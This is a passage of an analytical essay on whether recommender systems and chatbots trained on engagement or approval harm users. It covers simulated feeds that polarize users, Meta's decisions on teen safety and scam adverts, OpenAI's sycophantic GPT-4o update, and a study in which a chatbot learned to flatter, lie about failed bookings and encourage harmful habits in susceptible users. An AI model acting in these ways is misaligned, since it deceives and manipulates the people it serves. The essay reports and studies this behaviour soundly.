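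With left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to infer their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they had come to like more. Right-wing users got the reverse. The system showed the centrist user mostly centrist posts because it could not polarize that user. The same pattern appeared with users the system had not encountered in training.

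Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the sequence and then kept recommending whichever source had done best. It earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because the training kept producing the harmful strategy when a safer one was about as good. The similar reward would also make the cost test easy to apply, since an operator who kept the tampering could not claim that removing it was expensive. However, the rule's random phase included some opposing posts, so part of its reward may have come from polarizing users by accident.

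### The price of leaving tastes alone

The loss was much larger in another simulation, from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), in which all users began with similar tastes. People with certain other tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The researchers scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a feed of random items, which the researchers treated as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

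| Training | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run training increased engagement by 31%, but users were choosing items that had no value by their original standards. The system trained on the next choice also shifted users' tastes, though less. A recommender can therefore change people without being rewarded for it.

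The penalty worked, but engagement was 30% lower than with unpenalized long-run training and about 8% lower than with a system trained only on the next choice. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though few companies would describe a 30% loss that way. Facebook weakened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts to protect visits, so it would probably have resisted a loss of either size.

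These figures can't predict what a real company would lose, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that would reward manipulation. They also noted that nobody had yet measured how much of this undesirable influence occurs in practice.

Real users may also resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know that a feed influences them and respond by consuming less of what it recommends. This can prevent or limit unwanted changes of opinion while leaving people some benefit from the feed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of friends and finds conditions in which such users are better off despite consuming less. People can only resist changes they notice, but if many resisted in this way, the operator would lose engagement by changing users, and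 long-run training would be less likely to favour it.

### What companies have reported

Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube, Meta and others that significantly improved recommenders' performance using reinforcement learning. That doesn't establish how far ahead the systems planned, or whether they chose posts at all. A commenter on the Forum post pointed to a Facebook paper about using reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. The method can plan ahead, but the commenter could not tell whether a short-sighted one would have worked as well.

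Spotify has been more explicit in *Impatient Bandits* (2025), which describes its work on recommendations whose benefits take months to appear. One model predicts whether a listener will briefly engage with an item, and a "stickiness" model predicts how strong a habit of listening to it they will form. The paper also says that the industry commonly trains systems to predict brief engagement and then shows whatever scores highest. X's published formula takes this short-term approach by adding up predicted reactions to each post.

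A feed can change people without having learned to do so. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed made some users' views more conservative. If X trained its model only to predict immediate reactions, that shift was probably a by-product, unless the company, in testing successive versions, happened to choose ones that produced it.

Research on feeds that narrow or radicalize their users has not settled the matter either. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) report that the evidence is mixed and that definitions vary between papers. The software also updates itself at the same time as users follow their own interests and creators adapt to the formula, as publishers did on Facebook.

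### A sleep reminder that kept people up

One large experiment separates some of these influences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, it gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Once one of the videos had appeared to a user, the platform stopped the boost for that user. The study compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

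Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Only 18% of the boosted group had seen a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so an average rise of this size would imply a very large effect on the people who saw one.

In Luo and colleagues' explanation, the recommender had little evidence of whether some users liked celebrity videos because it had rarely shown them any. On this account, the campaign's reminders revealed tastes that these users already had, and the recommender then showed them more such content.

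Creators' habits are unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups drew on the same pool of videos. It is harder to tell whether the reminders revealed a taste or created one, since in both cases people watch more celebrity videos and the recommender responds. The platform could test this by preventing the recommender from learning from some users' responses to the campaign. If those users still watched more celebrity videos than the control group after the campaign, when both were offered the same selection, their tastes had probably changed.

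The platform promoted the campaign as concern for users' sleep, but it earns money from the time they spend on it. Its decision to keep or drop the new recommendations after seeing the results would be good evidence of whether it valued users' sleep or its revenue more.

### Whether the operator would mind

Krueger and colleagues treat changing users as a kind of cheating, because the designers asked for accuracy and meant the system to achieve it through better predictions. But an operator may have meant something else. Russell argues that predictable users bring in more revenue, so a company that wants revenue would be getting what it wants. In the earlier notation, *M* and *G* both rise. If *W* falls, the principal is misaligned, even if nobody at the company planned the effect.

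An operator may openly want to shape behaviour, as in Spotify's case. The researchers hypothesise that listening habits make people more satisfied in the long run. If a listener is glad to have a podcast to return to every week, neither diagnosis applies, because nothing has gone wrong.

Harm from a recommender is hard to judge when the system has changed the standards people use to judge it. Tomas may sincerely say he enjoys angry posts, although he would once have been sorry to hear it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models how a person's earlier and later preferences can value the same event differently, and shows that existing training methods may reward questionable influence. The same concern applies to chatbots that learn to manipulate people for approval.

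*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and at each step. It measures the shift against what would have happened under a baseline policy. The measured shift depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A feed of random items, a chronological feed and no feed could each give a different answer.

To diagnose a real company, an investigator would want to know over what period its training counts rewards and whether the system uses each user's history. The most useful experiment would give one random group a feed trained on long-term rewards and another a feed trained on immediate reactions, then survey both groups' tastes for a year. If the first group became easier to predict and most of its extra engagement came from people whose tastes had changed, the system would probably have learned to change its users. The response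 test would then show whether its objective was faulty or matched what the executives wanted.

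## Teenage use and fraudulent advertising in Meta's records

Unlike a simulated recommender, Meta has executives who write emails, approve launches and testify in court. Since 2023, lawsuits and leaks have made public many of their decisions about teenagers on Instagram and about fraudulent adverts. These records help show what Meta's leaders were willing to tolerate once they knew of a harm.

### Knowing, accepting and aiming

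Executives *know* of a harm if they have received credible evidence of it and believe it. They *accept* the harm if they also have a workable way to reduce it and reject it for the sake of something else. They *aim* at the harm if they want it for itself or need it to get what they want. A brewery that opposes a cheap and effective measure against drunk driving accepts some deaths, but it would be just as willing to sell the same beer to people who took taxis. Someone who burns down a warehouse for the insurance money aims at the fire, because the payout depends on it.

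Accepting a harm is different from aiming at it. If the harm disappeared and everything else, including revenue, stayed the same, an executive who had accepted it would have no reason to object, but one who had aimed at it would try to bring it back.

To be misaligned, a principal only has to accept the harm. A company that rejects a calmer feed because it would reduce visits prefers the harmful feed, even if nobody there enjoys the harm. But knowing about a harm is not enough to make a company misaligned. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, but they may have no affordable way to prevent the remaining deaths, and the cars may do more good than harm.

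### Targets for teenagers' time

Emails that plaintiffs quoted in court filings show that Zuckerberg made teenagers the company's top priority for 2017 and that staff described the overall goal as the total time teenagers spent. In another email, from 2018, an employee put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at about $270.

At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer showed Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had proposed increasing time spent by more than 10%. Zuckerberg replied that the company had since changed its approach. The lawyer also produced a later Instagram document with milestones for average daily use across users of all ages, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg described these as a way to check how the app was doing, not as goals.

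Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was blunter at another trial, in Oakland that August. He testified that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety and designed its products around how often and how long people used them (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). He had worked on users' wellbeing at the company, so he could describe how it received such work, but he did not make the final decisions.

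A target for time spent shows that a company aims at use, as most companies do. A publisher, for example, hopes that teenagers will spend longer with its novels. The accusation against Meta concerns compulsive use, meaning time that teenagers would like to cut back but can't. With compulsive use, there is very little difference between accepting the harm and aiming at it. If a girl scrolls until 2 a.m. against her own wishes, those minutes are the harm and also count towards the target, so the company can't remove the harm without losing the minutes.

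Still, executives may have set the target because they thought people spend time on things they value. In that case, time was a proxy for value, and the target was a faulty objective. Their responses when staff proposed specific protections are better evidence of their intentions.

### Project Daisy

In 2019, Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on other people's posts, while users could still see the number on their own. The project, which the company called *Project Daisy*, was meant to relieve teenagers' worry about how many likes they would get.

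In the tests, Instagram's revenue fell by about 1% (margin of error: 0.1% to 1.9%), and clicks on adverts fell by 0.9%. Facebook ran a smaller test in Australia and detected no change in revenue, but clicks on adverts fell by 0.4%.

The benefits were harder to measure. Likes mattered less to people who tried the version that hid them, and some teenagers reported good effects on themselves and others. Other users missed the counts, which had helped them find popular posts. School districts suing Meta allege that its researchers expected hidden likes to make users significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves. However, the Stanford and Northeastern researchers saw no improvement for teenagers. Meta's team tentatively recommended a launch on Instagram but called it "a judgment call", and cited enthusiasm among policymakers, journalists and academics as one reason in favour.

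Instagram planned to launch Daisy in March 2020 but didn't. Staff then considered blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. When Instagram released it in May 2021, users had to switch it on. The company said it was giving people a choice because some liked the change and others found it annoying.

That explains why Instagram made the setting optional, but not why it left the counts visible by default. Users would have had the same choice if Instagram had hidden the counts and let people switch them back on. Many people never change their settings, so an option that few people find will cost little revenue and do little good. Instagram could reasonably have hidden the counts for teenagers and kept them visible for adults who found them useful. Facebook could have done the same. It dropped Daisy partly because older users seldom worried about likes, but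 the results for teenagers, who were only about 5% of its users, resembled those on Instagram.

Meta weakened the fix after seeing the results (the response test), and the full version would have noticeably reduced its revenue (the cost test). This suggests that the company accepted some harm to protect its income, though the harm may have been small because the fix's benefit was uncertain.

### Filters and private accounts

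Daisy was one of several protections that reached senior managers:

| Measure | Expected cost to Meta | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Hide like counts | About 1% of Instagram's revenue | Made it optional in 2021 |
| Remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Unknown | Zuckerberg rejected the proposal; Meta later blocked these filters for teenagers |
| Make teenagers' accounts private by default | 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year | Began with new users under 16 in 2021 and extended it in 2024 |
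| Hire more staff to work on addiction, self-harm and bullying | Salaries | Turned down the request in 2021 |

Several senior executives and outside advisers supported the ban on filters. According to a complaint by Massachusetts, Zuckerberg answered that people clearly wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing they were harmful. The state says his claim about the data was false. If he believed it, he did not know of the harm and so can't have accepted it. His answer would be much harder to excuse if someone had shown him good data.

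The delay over private accounts is more revealing, because the school districts' filing includes an estimate of how many users Instagram would lose. Meta's researchers recommended the change in 2019 to protect teenagers from unwanted contact with strangers. The company then asked its growth team to study the effect, and the team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. If each was worth the $270 in the 2018 email, one year's loss would come to about $400 million. This figure is rough, because the $270 applied to 13-year-olds, and the teenagers most likely to leave may have been worth less than average.

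If the allegations are accurate, managers knew about the risk, had a fix and hesitated because it would reduce growth. But Meta eventually made the change, and began before the newspaper reports of autumn 2021 made teenage safety a scandal, which counts slightly in its favour. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which documents to quote.

### Project Mercury

The school districts' filing also describes Project Mercury, a study that Meta began with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. Researchers had people stop using Facebook or Instagram and asked how they felt. Those who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others.

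The districts allege that Meta then ended the study and dismissed the findings as a product of the "existing media narrative" about the company. They say staff privately told Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, that the conclusions were valid. One employee reportedly compared keeping quiet about the findings to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

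The objection has some force, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and if they have read for years that it makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better without it. One week is also a short time, and the finding was not specifically about teenagers. A published 2020 experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues has the same problem with expectations, but its result was in the same direction. People paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

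Meta has made similar objections to its earlier research on Instagram. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported an internal finding that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that the figure did not apply to all teenage girls and that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. It also said that body image was one of 12 problems in a survey, and that on each of the other 11, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These are fair points about the survey, but they also show why a company would want experiments, since people can be wrong about what makes them feel better or worse.

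Mercury's flaws were a reason to run a better experiment. Meta could have reduced notifications or hidden like counts for a random group of users, without telling them what it was testing, and surveyed everyone's mood. If it dropped the question instead, executives avoided finding out whether the harm was real, which is a poor response to a credible warning but doesn't show that they believed it. The cost test can't be applied to Mercury, because nobody expects a company to fix its product by having all its users stop using it.

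### The states' trial

In October 2023, a coalition of states sued Meta in federal court. They accused it of designing features that encouraged compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. Meta replied that it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families, according to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023).

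In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the states' claims before trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that she found factual disputes about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13. She also ruled that, if the federal children's privacy law applied, Meta had not met that law's notice and consent requirements.

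The jury trial began in Oakland on August 18, with four of the states presenting their case. In its first days, a witness called some of Meta's safety tools "designed to fail", AFP reported in *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'* (2026). On August 25, Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, began defending the company's record. The two sides announced a settlement the next day, before Zuckerberg could take the stand.

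The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate agreement for more than $1 billion, while New Mexico, whose jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March, according to Leib (2026) in *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*, did not join. The main terms for users under 18 are:

- **Time.** Facebook and Instagram together have a limit of two hours a day, and both are blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., apart from direct messages. Teenagers also get prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use.
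- **Feed.** Teenagers can choose a feed without personalized recommendations, and parents can require it.
- **Appearance.** Meta hides the number of likes by default and blocks filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup.
- **Oversight.** An independent auditor checks whether Meta complies, and a new foundation will study teenagers' wellbeing with data from users who consent.

Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) calls the time limit a "hard cap", whereas Meta (2026) calls it a default that teenagers can turn off with a parent's permission. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also says a parent can lift it.

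The $17 billion is also a maximum. According to the Minnesota announcement, $12.2 billion is guaranteed and the rest depends on what other platforms do. Meta, which includes Texas in its figures, expects to pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and a further $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The $12.7 billion averages $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's net profit in the latest quarter was around $16 billion, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

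### What the settlement left undecided

Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the day it was announced. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The jury never decided whether the company had deceived the public, whether its designs had harmed teenagers or what its executives had known. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

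The settlement reveals little about whether Meta's leaders thought the accusations were true, although William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said that Meta had "essentially surrendered at trial" (MLex, 2026). A company that thought itself innocent might also have settled to avoid a larger penalty. In *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins*, Mekelburg (2026) reports that Meta calculated its possible penalties at up to $1.4 trillion, while a lawyer for California put the figure closer to $193 billion. Even at the lower figure, settling for $12.7 billion makes financial sense if the chance of losing that much is above about 7%.

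Meta agreed to hide teenagers' like counts five years after declining to hide them by default, but by then it was facing a jury and enormous penalties, so the agreement is equally weak evidence of Meta's goals.

The two-hour time limit will fall to one hour per app only if competitors accept similar terms. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. If that is right, acting alone would lose Meta users without protecting them, so even a company that cares about teenagers could reasonably set this condition. A company that cares only about its share of their time would also have reason to set it. Data on how long teenagers spent on all their apps after the two-hour limit began would help test Meta's argument.

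*Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, argues that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so a design that holds their attention is the business model "working as intended". On this view, the principal is misaligned. The business model gives Meta a motive, but a motive doesn't show what executives did when safety and revenue conflicted. The decisions about Daisy and private accounts are more direct evidence of that.

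### Adverts from suspected fraudsters

Meta also uses a recommender to choose adverts. The software ranks them by how much each advertiser will pay and how likely a user is to respond, so a convincing fraudulent advert can rank highly. In November 2025, Reuters published the contents of internal documents about how Meta dealt with such adverts.

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Another document estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud. These brought in about $7 billion a year. Users who clicked on scam adverts were likely to see more of them, because the software treated clicks as a sign of interest. Using clicks this way produces that result even if nobody intends it.

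Stone said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he did not give a corrected figure. He also said that the documents presented a selective view of the company's work, and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Some caution is reasonable, because a wrongful ban can ruin a small business. The threshold also implies a particular trade-off. Suppose that wrongly banning an honest advertiser does harm *A*, and leaving a fraudster active does harm *F*. If the software's probability of fraud is *p*, a ban does less expected harm when

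*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *A*.

At *p* = 0.95, the two sides are equal when *A* is 19 times *F*. If banning and doing nothing were the only choices, Meta was treating one wrongful ban as equal in harm to 19 active fraudsters. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape criminal punishment than for one innocent person to suffer it. A company might also set a high threshold because it wants the suspects' money, and we can't tell from the threshold alone which reason Meta had.

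When Meta's software flagged an advertiser as suspicious, but with less than 95% certainty, Meta charged that advertiser more. The stated purpose was to discourage suspicious adverts, and a higher price probably does discourage some, but it also brings in more money from each advert that remains. In an invented example, suspected fraudsters buy 1,000 adverts at $10 each, for $10,000, and Meta then raises the price to $12.50. If they now buy 700 adverts, Meta earns $8,750 and has given up revenue to reduce fraud. If they buy 900, it earns $11,250 and profits from the penalty. The effect on total revenue would show which case was closer to what happened, though even a profitable penalty could have been an honest attempt to reduce fraud.

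### What the ceiling allowed

The clearest evidence about costs is a February 2025 document. In the first half of that year, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue. Revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge urged caution and explained that the limit included losses from honest adverts blocked by mistake.

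The other figures give an estimate of how much fraud that would stop. If 15 billion views a day earned $7 billion a year, 1,000 views earned about $1.28. Giving up $135 million would prevent about 106 billion views, which is only about a week's worth of higher-risk scam adverts, or 3.9% of the six-month total.

This calculation assumes that Meta lost all the revenue from each advert it removed, that it removed no honest adverts, and that the team's targets earned the average amount per view. Changing the first two assumptions makes a large difference:

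| Assumption | Higher-risk scam adverts removed before reaching the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Meta loses all the revenue and removes no honest adverts | 3.9% |
| For every $1 of scam adverts, it also loses $1 of honest ones | 1.9% |
| Other advertisers fill the space and replace 80% of the revenue | 19% |

The last row may be the most realistic, since Meta sells its advertising space by auction and another bidder can usually replace a banned one. Preventing 1,000 views would then cost Meta only about 26 cents.

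If the ceiling stopped the team from doing more, Meta was unwilling to pay $1.28, or perhaps 26 cents, to prevent another 1,000 views. A fraudster who pays $1.28 for 1,000 views presumably expects to take at least that much from the people who see them. Some fraudsters pay with stolen cards or misjudge their returns, but on average victims probably lose more than Meta earns from the adverts.

All this depends on whether the ceiling limited enforcement. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support him. The company planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a fall of 2.8 percentage points, or nearly 19 times the ceiling. Meta could have met that target and stayed under the ceiling only if other adverts replaced nearly all the lost revenue, or if the ceiling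 applied to just part of the work. It would help to know whether the team ever reached the ceiling and, if it did, what happened to its next proposal.

A document from November 2024 is harder to explain away. In it, staff calculated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts that carried a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. They noted that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to the document, leadership had decided to tighten checks on advertisers only in response to impending regulation. Stone disputed that this was the company's policy.

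On the response test, managers knew of the fraud, had ways to reduce it and chose to act gradually. On the cost test, they recorded what they might lose by acting faster. Together with the comparison between income and fines, this is fairly strong evidence that Meta accepted the fraud for the sake of revenue, and so was a misaligned principal at least in late 2024 and early 2025. It is not evidence that Meta wanted the fraud itself, since the company planned to reduce it and would presumably have been glad to earn the same $16 billion from honest advertisers.

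The later fall in user reports is encouraging, and part of it came before Reuters published the documents. But reports can also fall because frauds become more convincing or because users stop complaining. The amount of money victims lost would be a better measure.

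## A chatbot trained on users' approval

Developers can train a chatbot on users' reactions, as they can a feed, although a chatbot writes its own replies and a feed arranges other people's posts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised users extravagantly. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

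### A new signal in the training

OpenAI first trains a model on text and on examples of good replies, then improves it with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies. The company believes that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

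A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher on the primary signal alone. If the thumbs signal is added with weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher when *w* exceeds 0.5.

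In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may give a compliment a thumbs-up today and trust the chatbot less next month. If OpenAI wanted users to be satisfied in the long run, its metric, *M*, did not match its goal, *G*.

### Why the tests did not stop it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and most results looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But a model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, so the trial was a poor check on the new signal.

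None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The published accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Neither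 account establishes whether the people who approved the launch had heard only about an odd tone, and so didn't know of the harm, or had read the channel and went ahead despite a fairly precise warning.

OpenAI completed the launch on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began to withdraw the model completely, which took about a day.

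On the response test, such a quick reversal points to a faulty objective, but the evidence is weaker because users were already ridiculing the update in public, and keeping it could have damaged the company. On the cost test, OpenAI did give something up, since four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were more likely to come back to this version every day. But nobody knows whether that gain would have lasted despite the ridicule.

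### What a return visit was worth

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by its technical merit. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is probably true for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. On this view, return visits are a proxy for usefulness, and the proxy failed with the April update.

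OpenAI already had some reason to doubt the proxy. It had worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Either way, a rise in daily use isn't enough to show that users are better off.

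The withdrawal also removed only the worst of the flattery. OpenAI restored its late-March version, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. We can't tell how many of these crises a less flattering chatbot would have prevented.

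GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If the new model's manner did reduce use, releasing it is better evidence of concern for users than the April withdrawal, which only undid a days-old change that people were mocking. Turley also cited intense competition, which could explain some of the disappointing numbers.

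In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that training on such signals had greatly increased GPT-4o's daily users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. According to further passages quoted in a blog post of the same title by ziyunli, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this training showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, and some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

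By then, OpenAI knew what training on approval could do. That makes a second failure of the same kind much harder to excuse, but it doesn't mean the company was choosing flattery, because Altman reportedly believed that it had dealt with the worst effects. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users believed the company flattered them deliberately to keep them engaged, while others blamed a side effect of training.

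The chatbot's sycophancy in April 2025 is better explained as a side effect of its training than as OpenAI's aim. The later evidence is less clear, and OpenAI's actual goal may have been shifting from usefulness towards daily use. In May 2025 the company promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. How it handled a version that raised daily use but failed a sycophancy test would show whether it meant this.

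### Learning whom to flatter

The April update flattered so many people that users noticed within hours. A chatbot that flattered only the people most likely to reward it would be much harder to catch. Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced such a chatbot in simulation, which they described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

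The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then trained the chatbot on both before the next round.

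| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A wish to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which fails because of a technical error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A strong opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

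Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well almost everywhere. Every simulated user gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit, which makes this result less surprising. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such feedback. The chatbot learned to identify these users and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

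Suppose, as an invented example, that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. Training on these ratings would favour a chatbot that encourages the susceptible users and gives the others honest advice.

| Strategy | Average rating if 2% of users are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Advise everyone honestly | 7.94 |
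| Encourage only the susceptible | 8.02 |

Targeting gets the highest average rating, but by only 0.08 points. A company that looked at average ratings would see a slight improvement and no sign of the harm. The chatbot doesn't need to be certain that a user is susceptible, because with these ratings, encouragement has the higher expected rating whenever that chance is above 60%.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could read a description of each user, which might say that a susceptible user was gullible. It could also learn to identify susceptible users from an arbitrary clue, such as susceptible users liking red and the others liking blue. When both groups opened with identical messages and the chatbot had to judge from the conversation that followed, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

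The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three-quarters of the total, had little effect on the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead.

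Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice enjoyed themselves afterwards. The experiments therefore show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. Unlike the simulated recommenders that gave up clicks early to change people's tastes, these chatbots learned from conversations of only one or two turns, so the problem doesn't depend on long-term planning.

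Small percentages of users also matter at ChatGPT's scale. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people.

### Users' tastes or developers' choices

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question how much users' ratings explain a chatbot's flattery. If the ratings are the cause, a developer can say that it only gave people what they asked for. The researchers tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, including *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better.

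The models were already sycophantic before preference training, with scores at least 92% as high as afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of excessive validation, the large increase came earlier, when developers trained the models on example replies. One model, OLMo 3, rose from 53% to 84% at that stage.

Developers choose those examples, so Yang and colleagues argue that developers may bear more of the responsibility than users. They also note that developers tend to benefit when flattery increases use. That gives developers a motive, but the study has no evidence that anyone chose the examples for that reason.

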